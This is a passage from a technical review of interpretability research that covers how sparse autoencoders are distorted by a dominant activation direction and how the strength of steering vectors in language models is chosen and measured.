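Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top-50 feature perpendicular to PC1. Summed over the 50 features, this did 97.5 per cent as much damage as removing the whole features in GPT-2, 92 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B and 71 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. But when they acted on all 50 features in Qwen at once, removing the parts along PC1 added 4.43 to the loss, while removing the perpendicular parts added 1.98. The model clearly depends on what the tiles reconstruct together, but a tile's individual rank is a poor guide to what it represents.

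The effect also depends on how one measures importance. In GPT-2, ignoring the loss at the first position raised top-50 sharing from 5.5 to 70 per cent without retraining. Replacing a feature's non-zero strengths with other typical non-zero values, instead of zero, gave 83 per cent. The same replacement in Pythia 1.4B gave only 27.5 per cent, so setting features to zero does not fully explain the problem there.

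In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that unstable features, which almost never recur across runs, matter little. Removing stable features did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also occupied a similar region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed.

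The two findings are compatible. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of unstable features. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries, tiles are only about 4 per cent of the features without a match, so a random sample would contain few of them. Delisle and Tan also find that, over a whole dictionary, more important features recur slightly more often. The reversal occurs only at the very top of the ranking, where researchers usually look.

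### Penalising feature strength

A penalty β(z₁ + … + z_m) costs 100β for the single aligned feature in the example and 500β for the pair. The preference holds in general. If e is the direction of an activation that the features rebuild exactly, then

‖h‖ = z₁(e·d₁) + z₂(e·d₂) + … ≤ z₁ + z₂ + …

because no cosine exceeds 1. The two sides are equal only if every active feature points exactly along h.

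Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. Across all pairs of five runs, top-50 sharing rose from 6.4 per cent without the penalty to 94.9 per cent at β = 0.3. Neither the average number of active features (64.0 to 63.5) nor FVU_content (0.1394 to 0.1387) changed much. SAEs of the older type, which rely on such a penalty for sparsity, had top-50 sharing of 95 to 100 per cent in all eight models tested.

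The number of moderately aligned features grew from 65 to 1,307 per dictionary, whereas the example suggests they would merge into one. They still made up 73 per cent of the top 50, but 72 per cent of them now recurred across runs, up from 3 per cent. The penalty probably gives one solution a lower loss than the others, and when PC1 occurs together with other content, the solution with the lowest loss need not be a single feature.

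The right β is also hard to predict. In separate GPT-2 runs that capped the size of gradients, β = 0.3 left only 53 features in use and none of the content explained. In Pythia 1.4B, a β of 0.1 was enough for 94 per cent sharing, while a β of 10 cut the number of active features to about 8 and left more than half of the content unexplained. Anyone using the penalty should try several values of β for each model and check reconstruction at each one.

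Another option is to start one feature along PC1. This raised top-50 sharing in GPT-2 from 5.5 to 68 per cent, but it increased FVU_content from 0.149 to 0.165.

### Changing the training data

The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out of training. As the earlier inspection of PC1 showed, this is enough in Llama 3.1 8B but does not help in Qwen 2.5 7B. It also works in GPT-2. Even in Llama, it works only if the text begins with the usual start marker. Without the marker, PC1 still accounts for 91 per cent of the variance after the first token is removed, presumably because a later token then develops large values too. In Gemma 2 2B, leaving out the first position lowers PC1's share of the variance only from 77 to 67 per cent, but leaving out all special tokens lowers it to 15 per cent. The SAE's output is unreliable for any tokens left out of training.

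Filtering by norm removes extreme tokens wherever they occur. For *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, trained without activations that had extremely large norms. These activations came mostly from Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B, especially at the first token. The report gives no cut-off, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3 8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three removed the same 0.8 per cent of tokens. At layer 30, the cut-off of 20 times the median removed none, so the choice of cut-off can matter.

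Delisle and Tan also trained their own SAEs with several kinds of preprocessing. The table gives FVU_content in the original activation space. "Ordinary" tokens have norms below ten times the median, which is also the cut-off they used for filtering.

| Training data | GPT-2, all tokens | GPT-2, ordinary tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B, all tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.323 | 0.278 |
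| Extreme norms removed | 76.9 | 0.134 | 253 | 0.343 |
| Each token normalised | 0.138 | – | 0.474 | – |
| Whitened | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.196 | 0.228 |
| PC1 bypassed | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.202 | 0.236 |

An SAE trained on filtered data fails completely on the tokens that the filter removed. In GPT-2 it does slightly better on the rest, so filtering is reasonable if users apply the same filter. In Qwen it does worse even on ordinary tokens. The ratio of content to total FVU on those tokens is still about 20, so PC1 holds roughly 95 per cent of their variance too. Qwen's problem therefore extends beyond a few extreme tokens, and no filter of this kind will fix it.

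### Normalising and whitening

Dividing each activation by its norm gives every token the same weight in training. Returning to the model's original scale means multiplying each reconstruction by its stored norm, which also multiplies the error. This probably explains why normalising made Qwen's content error worse when measured on raw activations. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 also normalise activations this way. For the same dictionary, content FVU is 1.03 times total FVU in the normalised space and 10.9 times total FVU in the original space.

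Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, normalise only the calculation that decides which features are active. In place of a dot product, they score feature i by

s_i = e^b ‖h_c‖^a cos(h_c, w_i) + b_i

where h_c is the activation after subtracting a learned offset and w_i is the feature's encoder direction. If a = 1, this is a dot product up to a constant, and if a = 0, the norm has no influence. Training was free to choose and settled on a = 0.26. On Qwen3 8B, both versions explained 77 per cent of the variance. The accuracy of classifiers that read a single SAE feature, averaged over eight datasets, rose from 66.7 to 80.8 per cent, or 81.3 when each feature had its own a. Sentiment was the exception, where the ordinary SAE did 3.5 points better.

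They attribute the gain to ordinary SAEs using features to detect large norms. Part of the gain comes from BatchTopK, which picks the largest strengths over a whole batch of tokens, so long activations take places from short ones. With plain TopK, the gain was smaller, at 5 to 7 points. There, a token's norm scales all its features' dot products equally, so it affects their order only through the offsets. In one diagnostic, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times too long on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. This is hard to reconcile with 77 per cent of variance explained overall, unless the two figures use different tokens or averages.

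Whitening equalises the variance of all directions, so PC1 can't dominate. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. For TopK SAEs, whitening raised single-feature classification from 75.4 to 80.9 per cent but lowered variance explained from 83.7 to 79.4 per cent. Scores on two tests of whether features separate different concepts improved greatly for SAEs with a strength penalty, but not significantly for TopK SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction gets worse because whitened SAEs use some features to represent directions that contain mostly noise.

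Delisle and Tan found that whitening reduced Qwen's content error by 39 per cent but raised total error to 2.4 times its usual value, so an SAE can reconstruct content better while getting a worse standard score. Their version of whitening adds a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance to each direction's variance before dividing. In Qwen, this added amount is about 300 times the average variance of the other directions, so whitening mostly shrinks PC1 and keeps the other directions in proportion to one another. That may be why the results resemble those of removing PC1, and it makes the experiment a weak test of full whitening.

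### Bypassing PC1 or ignoring its features

A bypass removes PC1 before the SAE sees the activation and restores it afterwards. With v as the PC1 direction, the SAE receives

(h − μ) − (v·(h − μ))v

and the removed term goes back into the reconstruction. This requires retraining and one extra stored number per token. In Qwen, replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions then added 44 per cent less to the loss than with an ordinary SAE. In the other models the improvement was 1 to 11 per cent.

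Much of the benefit probably comes from freeing features for other uses. At tokens with massive activations, ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active features for directions partly aligned with PC1. A bypassed SAE with 63 active features plus the PC1 number, also 64 values in total, kept 68 to 80 per cent of the improvement in content error in three models and 99 per cent in Qwen.

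The model still depends on the bypassed component. Fixing PC1 at its average value raised Llama 3.1 8B's loss from 2.60 to 4.61 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. In Llama, using the average for each token position instead restored the loss to 2.60, so PC1 contains little that the model uses beyond position. In Qwen, the same substitution lowered the loss only to 4.44, and an SAE that bypasses PC1 does not explain this remaining dependence.

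For an existing dictionary, one can leave PC1-aligned features out of the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed 0.7 to 3.9 per cent of features. This leaves the dictionary and its errors unchanged, and makes the rankings about as reproducible as a bypass does. The table shows the percentage of features that recur in another run.

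| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 after exclusion | Top 50 with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Excluding tokens is the sensible first step for anyone using a published SAE. Retraining with a bypass makes most sense for a model such as Qwen 2.5 7B, where excluding tokens doesn't help and the bypass greatly improves reconstruction.

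### What these corrections did not improve

Bypassing PC1 barely changed the results of sparse probing, in which a classifier may use only a few SAE features. With 20 features, average accuracy over four text-classification tasks changed by between −0.3 and +1.0 points, depending on the model. This is unsurprising, because PC1 was almost useless for these tasks. Classifiers that used only PC1 averaged 38 to 40 per cent, and removing PC1 from the raw activations did not change the accuracy of classifiers trained on them. Classifiers trained on raw activations were also more accurate (79 to 86 per cent) than those using 20 features from either kind of SAE (74 to 81 per cent).

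Delisle and Tan also had one language model describe each of the 100 most important features and another predict from the description where the feature was active. The AUROC of these predictions rose with a bypass in five models, for example from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia 1.4B. It fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma 2 2B. A likely reason for the drop in Llama is that its tiles are active almost only at the start marker, which is very easy to describe. Removing them would lower the average without making the remaining features less clear.

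Reproducibility over the whole dictionary didn't reliably improve either. It fell slightly in GPT-2, from 46.6 to 44.3 per cent, and rose in Qwen, from 47.8 to 61.4 per cent. PC1 therefore explains why the most important features differ between runs, but not why a third or more of all features do.

Better rankings did help in a test of editing behaviour. The researchers chose five features from the top 50 and changed their strengths to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. When PC1-aligned features were excluded, it worked in 9, 32 and 4 per cent of cases respectively, though the rate depends heavily on the strength of the edit. The success rate stayed at about 65 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and at zero in Pythia 160M.

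### Released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of content FVU to total FVU in published SAEs. A ratio near 1 means that total FVU, the usual score, accurately reflects how well the SAE reconstructs the content.

| Dictionary | Model | Median ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
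| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 2.1 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | Qwen3 8B | 98.8 | 4–220 |
| Qwen-Scope, norms up to 10 times the median | Qwen3 8B | 1.03 | 1.02–1.09 |

The low ratios are partly due to which tokens are measured and how activations are scaled. The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope measurements exclude start markers, and OpenAI's SAEs work on normalised activations. One of the Qwen-Scope SAEs at layer 7 has a total FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, which is worse than always predicting the mean activation. Its FVU is 0.24 on the 99.2 per cent of tokens with ordinary norms.

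A low ratio doesn't make an SAE good. The Llama Scope dictionaries leave 32 to 44 per cent of the content unexplained, while those in Gemma Scope 2 leave 11 to 36 per cent despite their higher ratio. (The models and dictionary sizes differ, so this isn't a ranking.)

Explained variance also depends on text length. A released SAE for Pythia 160M explains 97.6 per cent of the variance on texts of 128 tokens but 88.1 per cent on texts of 2,049 tokens, even though its content error is slightly lower on the long texts. Explained variance drops because the first token, which has a huge norm, makes up a smaller share of a long text.

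### Vision models and crosscoders

The same distortion occurs in the vision transformer DINOv2. PC1 accounts for 96.2 per cent of the variance of its patch activations, and an SAE with a total FVU of 0.013 has a content FVU of 0.343. In a version trained with registers, PC1 accounts for only 4 per cent, and the SAE has a total FVU of 0.428 and a content FVU of 0.441. The SAE on the model with registers therefore looks 33 times worse by total FVU, the usual score, although its content FVU is less than a third higher.

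In this experiment, bypassing PC1 lowered content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333, and the share of all features that recurred in another run fell from 29 to 17 per cent. The experiment used just 512 training images, so larger dictionaries trained on more data might behave differently.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trained SAEs on a smaller DINOv2 model and found the highest variance explained, 0.809, when the model had registers and the SAE saw all its tokens. The paper suggests that registers make the activations easier to model. That may be true, but comparing variance explained between models can't establish it unless the comparison also reports PC1's share of the variance in each model.

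A crosscoder is an SAE that rebuilds two sets of activations, such as those from two layers or two stages of training, from one list of features. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four such pairs from Pythia 1.4B. Only 3 to 4 per cent of the top 50 features recurred between runs, but 83 to 93 per cent did after the researchers bypassed PC1 in both inputs. Scaling the two inputs separately didn't help. If a crosscoder is used to find out what fine-tuning changed, a feature that seems new may therefore only be a different way of rebuilding PC1.

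### Dense features

SAEs are meant to learn features that are rarely active, yet most dictionaries contain some that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Several researchers have treated these dense features as training errors. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of all dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations. A new SAE trained on the remainder learned almost no dense features, but one trained after removing the same number of other features still learned them. The density therefore comes from the model's activations and not from the training procedure.

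Dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can go either way along a line. One such pair in Gemma rebuilds most of PC1. Other dense features have clearer roles:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.
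- Some in the last layers promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- Some act like entropy neurons, writing to directions that the output matrix ignores.

The evidence for the last group is causal, since removing one of these pairs lowered the entropy of the model's predictions. The effect shrank when the researchers held the normalisation divisor fixed. Some pairs in the middle layers seem to represent different ideas in different texts, which would make them impossible to label from examples pooled from many texts.

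Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features they found and think that some may be mixtures of several sparse ones. A dense feature is therefore worth testing before discarding, and a useful first step is to measure its cosine with PC1 and with the directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero.

### Checking someone else's SAE

Several checks help in judging an SAE that someone else trained:

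- Find out which tokens the SAE saw in training, how long the texts were and whether a filter removed extreme norms. Don't interpret its features on tokens it never saw.
- Measure PC1's share of the variance on the tokens used for scoring, and divide total FVU by one minus that share. If an SAE explains 99 per cent of the variance and PC1 holds 97 per cent, it may be missing a third of the rest. The shortcut fails if the SAE rebuilds PC1 badly, so compute FVU_content directly where possible.
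- Check whether the reported error refers to raw, normalised or whitened activations. Scores from different spaces aren't comparable.
- Replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and compare the loss with that of the unmodified model. If the developers used a filter, report the result with and without the filtered tokens.
- Train or obtain a second SAE with a different random seed, and measure how many of the top features recur. A good average over the whole dictionary can conceal a top 50 that is almost entirely different.
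- Repeat the importance ranking without PC1-aligned features and without the first position. If the list changes completely, any explanation built on the original list needs redoing.
- For a practical task, compare the SAE's features with a linear probe on the raw activations.

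## Choosing the strength of a steering vector

Additive steering adds a multiple of a vector v to a model's activations while it runs:

h_new = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the effect. The vector can be an SAE feature, but the usual choice is a difference between averages. To get a vector for refusal, for example, researchers write pairs of texts that give the same question a refusing and a complying answer. They record the activation at the answer in each text and average the differences:

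v = ( (h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + … + (h_N⁺ − h_N⁻) )/N

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built such vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 204 to 900 pairs per behaviour.

The effect of adding αv to an activation h depends on the length of αv relative to that of h, as with a block's write. If αv has length p and is at right angles to h, adding it multiplies the length of h by √(1 + p²/‖h‖²) and turns h by an angle whose tangent is p/‖h‖. The same α can therefore have a drastic effect for one token, layer or model and a negligible effect for another.

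### What a push of 1,000 does

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered three models along SAE features scaled to length one. They based their range of coefficients on the average norm of the prompt tokens' activations at the steered layer, which was about 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B.

In Qwen, a push of 1,000 at right angles to an activation of norm 1,577 should give a norm of √(1,577² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,867, which is 1.18 times the original, but the measured factor was 1.57. The norms of answer tokens can't explain the difference, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that they measured the factor on prompt tokens. They nevertheless attribute it to the lower average norm of answer tokens, about 840. A push of 1,000 at right angles would lengthen a vector of that norm by a factor of 1.55, close to the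 measured value.

A better explanation is that a few tokens with very large norms raised the prompt average. The cosine of 0.64 between the original and steered activations and the factor of 1.57 both imply a norm of about 830, and pushes of 500 and 1,500 imply nearly the same norm. One extreme token would be enough to raise the average this much. For example, a prompt with 19 tokens of norm 830 and one of norm 15,770 has an average norm of 1,577. The first token is the most likely candidate, because the Qwen Team found extreme norms in this model mostly there. However, the average also includes the chat template's tokens, so identifying the ones responsible would require a list of norms by token.

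The same calculation suggests that the averages for Gemma and Llama are also too high. The table uses pushes along random directions for those two models.

| Model | Average prompt norm | Push | Measured lengthening | Implied typical norm | Largest main coefficient, as a share of the average | As a share of the typical norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1,577 | 1,000 | 1.57 | 830 | 0.63 | 1.2 |
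| Gemma 2 2B | 772 | 345 | 1.24 | 470 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 17.9 | 1.74 | 13 | 0.29 | 0.8 |

Steering in the Llama experiment is about two thirds as strong as in the Qwen experiment relative to the norm of a typical token, but it looks less than half as strong relative to the mean norm. The median norm is a safer reference than the mean because one extreme token hardly changes it.

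### Three units of strength

Researchers report steering strength as a raw coefficient, a fraction of the activation's norm or a multiple of the observed class difference.

| Unit | Length of the push | What a value of 1 means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | α‖v‖ | Depends on how v was scaled | Can't be compared across models or layers |
| Fraction of the norm | c‖h‖ | A push as long as the activation itself | A value of 1 is usually far too strong |
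| Class difference | k times the distance between the class means | Moves the average negative example to the average positive one | Depends on the training examples |

A raw coefficient means little even for a fixed model and layer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest coefficient that raised refusals by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 SAE features reached this threshold, at coefficients between 2 and 10. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied a coefficient of 200 to a feature at the same layer of the same model, and their standard check flagged no broken text. The studies measured different behaviours, but their coefficients almost certainly have different units too.

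The norm fraction has two versions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales the push to each steered token's own norm, so every token turns by the same angle if the push is perpendicular to it. Raj instead gives every token the same push and reports its length as a fraction of the layer's average norm. The two versions are close for ordinary tokens but very different for a token with a massive activation.

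*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) shows why a fraction of 1 is a poor default. Zhou steered Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a vision-language model, to make it more likely to call earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe. The steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations for frightening and neutral photographs. At the three steered layers, this difference had a norm of 33 to 59, while the activations had norms of 244 to 391. A push with the same norm as the activations would therefore have been about seven times as long as the difference.

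Even one class difference was too much. On a test of recognising emotions in photographs, it cut average accuracy over the four classes from 61 to 34 per cent. Half a class difference raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27 to 76 per cent, while a random push of the same length had no significant effect. (The model also raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell unsafe buildings from others got somewhat worse.)

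Converting between the two units is easy. Half a class difference was about 0.07 of the norm at each layer, so a norm fraction of 0.07 would have given nearly the same push. The class difference is a better starting point for a search, because it reflects a change that occurs in real activations. The norm fraction is more useful for comparing models, and reporting both requires only one extra number.

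### Does steerability grow with model size?

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show that raw units can easily mislead. They built vectors for concepts such as Paris by averaging the activations of sentences about the concept and subtracting the average for neutral sentences. They then steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At first they used unscaled vectors, a fixed coefficient and a fixed layer, and scored the probability of the concept's first token. The effect rose steadily with model size, which made larger models look easier to steer. They present this claim as what a default procedure would find and don't attribute it to earlier researchers.

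Across models, the vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the activation's norm, with no clear relation to model size. The same coefficient therefore changed one model's activations more than twice as much, relative to their norm, as another's.

Wu and colleagues then corrected three things. They set the push as a fraction of the norm. They measured how much it raised the log-probability of words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel" relative to words for a control concept such as Tokyo. They also chose the layer and strength on three quarters of their 24 concepts and tested them on the rest, rotating the groups. Steering now worked in all five models. The effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size, but the trend was not significant (95 per cent interval −0.11 to +0.73), though they note that a moderate rise remains possible.

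The interval understates the uncertainty because it comes from resampling concepts, which leaves out differences between models that are unrelated to size. From the smallest model to the largest, the average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. A regression on these five averages gives almost the same slope, but its interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3, so we can't tell from these models whether steerability rises or falls with size.

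Wu and colleagues conclude that the original trend depended on the combination of raw units, the first-token score, and a fixed layer and strength, and that correcting any one of these removes it. Their experiment establishes this only for the score. They tested raw and scaled units, each with a fixed and a selected layer and strength, and found no significant trend in any of the four combinations, but all four used the corrected score. With raw units and a fixed layer and strength, the slope was 0.22 with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, which only just includes zero. Testing the other two corrections separately would require keeping the original first-token score.

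The choice of layer and strength matters. A concept passed the test if its own vector favoured its words, the control concept's vector had the opposite effect and random vectors did neither. With a push equal to the norm at two thirds of the model's depth, the pass rates in the five models were 50, 88, 25, 50 and 25 per cent. Selecting the layer and strength raised them to 71, 100, 79, 79 and 75 per cent.

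These scores don't measure whether the model can still write. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Paris vector at 0.2 of the norm moved a story's setting to a Parisian street, and the prose stayed fluent. At 0.35, the model only repeated words such as "Parisian" and "France". Wu and colleagues searched strengths from 0.25 to 4 in the Qwen3 models, so some of their best scores may come from models that could no longer produce usable text.

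### Equal fractions have unequal effects

The same fraction of the norm doesn't have the same effect at every depth. Raj steered one behaviour at a time with a push of 0.20 of the average norm, at seven depths in each model, and measured the change in the other six behaviours. The average change in the probability of the behaviour-matching answer was 0.036 at 42 per cent of the model's depth, two to six times the 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. These are side effects, so they don't directly measure the effect on the steered behaviour.

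Part of the reason is that a vector added at an early layer passes through more blocks, which can amplify or counteract it. The norm of the residual stream also grows with depth. At the 4.5 per cent growth per layer that Heimersheim and Turner measured in GPT-2 XL, the norm doubles in about 16 layers. A vector added at 0.20 of the norm would then be 0.10 of the norm if later blocks did not change it.

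The best depth for steering also varies. In Raj's experiments it was 35 to 52 per cent of the way through two Llama models and Mistral 7B, and 63 to 70 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. Wu and colleagues' method selected a depth of about 80 per cent in every Qwen3 model, but this was the deepest of only three options. They also scored the probability of particular words, which steering at a late layer can raise almost directly, whereas Raj scored choices between two answers.

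Khan and colleagues found that deeper layers needed larger coefficients. In Gemma 2 9B, 3 per cent of features failed to reach their refusal threshold at 48 per cent depth, while 46 per cent failed at 86 per cent depth. They used the same raw coefficients at both layers, so the growth of the activation norm with depth could explain much of the difference. Repeating the test with coefficients set as fractions of each layer's norm would show how much of the difference remains.

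Direction matters even when depth and strength are the same. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added a vector of length 17.9 to Llama 3.1 8B's activations, along either an SAE feature or a random direction. This lengthened the activations by factors of 1.62 and 1.74 respectively. On ordinary tasks such as writing a recipe, the variety of words in the answers fell to 27 per cent of normal with the feature and 90 per cent with the random direction. A norm fraction measures only the size of an intervention, so it isn't enough to predict the effect.

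### Whether to steer the sink token

Steering at every position includes the first token, which is usually an attention sink. How much this matters depends on the unit used for steering strength. In the Qwen example, ordinary tokens have a norm of 830 and the sink has a norm of 15,770. A fixed push of 166, or 0.20 of the ordinary norm, turns an ordinary token by 11 degrees but the sink by only 0.6 degrees. If the push is 0.20 of each token's own norm, the sink receives a push of 3,154 and also turns by 11 degrees.

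Turning the sink this far could do damage in two ways. Attention heads identify the sink by its nearly constant key, which the push changes. Many heads also depend on the sink's value vector being close to zero. The push adds a component to that vector, and a head that gives the sink 90 per cent of its attention would pass the component on to every later token. The model would then receive the steering vector by a second route, at a strength that was not deliberately set.

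The safest default is therefore to leave out any token with an extreme norm, both when steering and when calculating the average norm. This recommendation relies on how sinks work, since none of these experiments compares steering with and without the sink. It fits Shi and colleagues' finding that accuracy in Qwen3 4B dropped sharply when they masked the largest coordinates of such a token. Raj avoids the problem by steering only from the start of the model's answer, which leaves the sink in the prompt unchanged.

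### Agreement between pairs predicts reliability

A steering vector can work on average and still have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on many individual prompts. Braun (2025) studied this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about assistant behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the differences h_i⁺ − h_i⁻ from the training pairs pointed in similar directions.

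Agreement also affects the vector's length. Suppose every difference has length one and the average cosine between two of them is ρ. Then

‖v‖² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

With many pairs, ‖v‖ is close to both √ρ and the average cosine between a single difference and v. If ρ is 0.64, v has length 0.8, and if ρ is 0.04, it has length 0.2. With only 25 pairs, unrelated differences would also give a length of 0.2.

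A short vector can therefore be a sign that the pairs disagree. Scaling every vector to length one before steering removes this sign, and it enlarges the vector from the disagreeing pairs four times as much as the other. The degree of agreement is worth recording before any rescaling.

Braun's other predictor is how well the positive and negative examples separate along v. Suppose the values in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are 4 apart. Adding the difference between the averages to the negative examples raises the share of them past the midpoint from 2 to 98 per cent. With a standard deviation of 8, the share rises only from 40 to 60 per cent. A larger α would move more of them past the midpoint, but it would also push those already past it far beyond the usual range.

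Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour well. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions. Vectors from different prompt styles also pointed in different directions yet worked about equally well, so a low cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour isn't a sign that either has failed.

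High agreement among the pairs doesn't guarantee a good vector either, because they may agree on something irrelevant. Xenos and colleagues built vectors from training examples, about 90 per cent of which came from one group of topics. The cosine between a simple mean-based vector and the topic direction reached 0.85, and the vector's steering score fell from 0.57 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2. At that cosine, the part of the vector perpendicular to the topic direction is only about half the vector's length, so raising α to compensate would add more of the topic than of the concept.

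### Finding the usable range

No unit of strength guarantees an effect, so researchers have to test a range of strengths. As the strength increases, the effect usually rises, peaks and then declines as the text breaks down, and the type of behaviour can also change. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3 1.7B with a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's nature contained a disclaimer. A coefficient of +500 reduced this to 34.4 per cent, and the answers took on a contemplative, philosophical style instead. At +1,000 the disclaimers disappeared and the text lost most of its variety.

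Common checks for broken text can miss such damage. At +500, a detector for very short answers and immediately repeated words or characters flagged nothing, although word variety had fallen to 46 per cent of normal. Only 12 of 96 answers passed a stricter test of phrase repetition and word variety, compared with 89 without steering. The probability the unsteered model assigns to the text is also a poor check, because repetitive text is easy to predict. A sweep should also measure word variety, and someone should read a sample of the answers.

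Raj used a stricter procedure. Raj chose the layer using validation data on the behaviour alone, and chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the estimated loss on three general benchmarks, including its margin of error, within a fixed limit. Raj then tested both choices, unchanged, on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, the best choice was no steering in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 passed the new tests. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed.

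Other abilities declined even when losses on the three benchmarks were kept within the three-point limit. At that limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, although the test had only 64 questions and the drop was clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6 per cent, and it tended to rise more when the push was a larger fraction of the norm.

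## Adding, rotating or rescaling an activation

Adding a steering vector changes an activation's direction and norm, and a single coefficient controls both. Rotating the activation changes only its direction. Advocates of rotation argue that this makes steering easier to control and less damaging to the model's other abilities. Experiments that vary angle and norm separately support the claim about control better than the claim about damage.

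### The operations in two dimensions

Let s be the steering vector scaled to length one, and let c be the cosine between s and the activation h. Any activation splits into a part along s and a part at right angles to it:

h = ‖h‖ (cs + √(1 − c²) p)

Here p has length one and is perpendicular to s. The operations are then:

- **Addition:** h_new = h + αs
- **Addition, then renormalisation:** h_new = ‖h‖ (h + αs)/‖h + αs‖
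- **Rotation to a set cosine γ:** h_new = ‖h‖ (γs + √(1 − γ²) p)
- **Rotation with rescaling:** h_new = β‖h‖ (γs + √(1 − γ²) p)

Suppose s = (1, 0) and two tokens have activations (0, 10) and (0, 40). Both activations start at right angles to s. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given vector.

| Operation | Result for (0, 10) | Norm | Cosine | Result for (0, 40) | Norm | Cosine |
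|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 7.5s | (7.5, 10) | 12.5 | 0.60 | (7.5, 40) | 40.7 | 0.18 |
| Add 7.5s, then renormalise | (6, 8) | 10 | 0.60 | (7.4, 39.3) | 40 | 0.18 |
| Rotate to cosine 0.6 | (6, 8) | 10 | 0.60 | (24, 32) | 40 | 0.60 |
| Rotate, then enlarge by 1.25 | (7.5, 10) | 12.5 | 0.60 | (30, 40) | 50 | 0.60 |

For the shorter activation, adding and renormalising gives exactly the same result as rotating. The two always agree if the coefficient suits the token:

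α = ‖h‖ ( γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c )

In practice, adding a steering vector differs from rotating the activation because researchers usually scale the vector by the same coefficient α at every token, which turns long activations less than short ones. Rotating to a set cosine brings every token's activation to the same angle with the steering vector.

The table also shows a drawback of rotation, which shortens the part of the activation at right angles to s from 10 to 8, whereas addition leaves it at 10. Multiplying the rotated activation by 1.25 restores that part to 10.

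### The case for rotation

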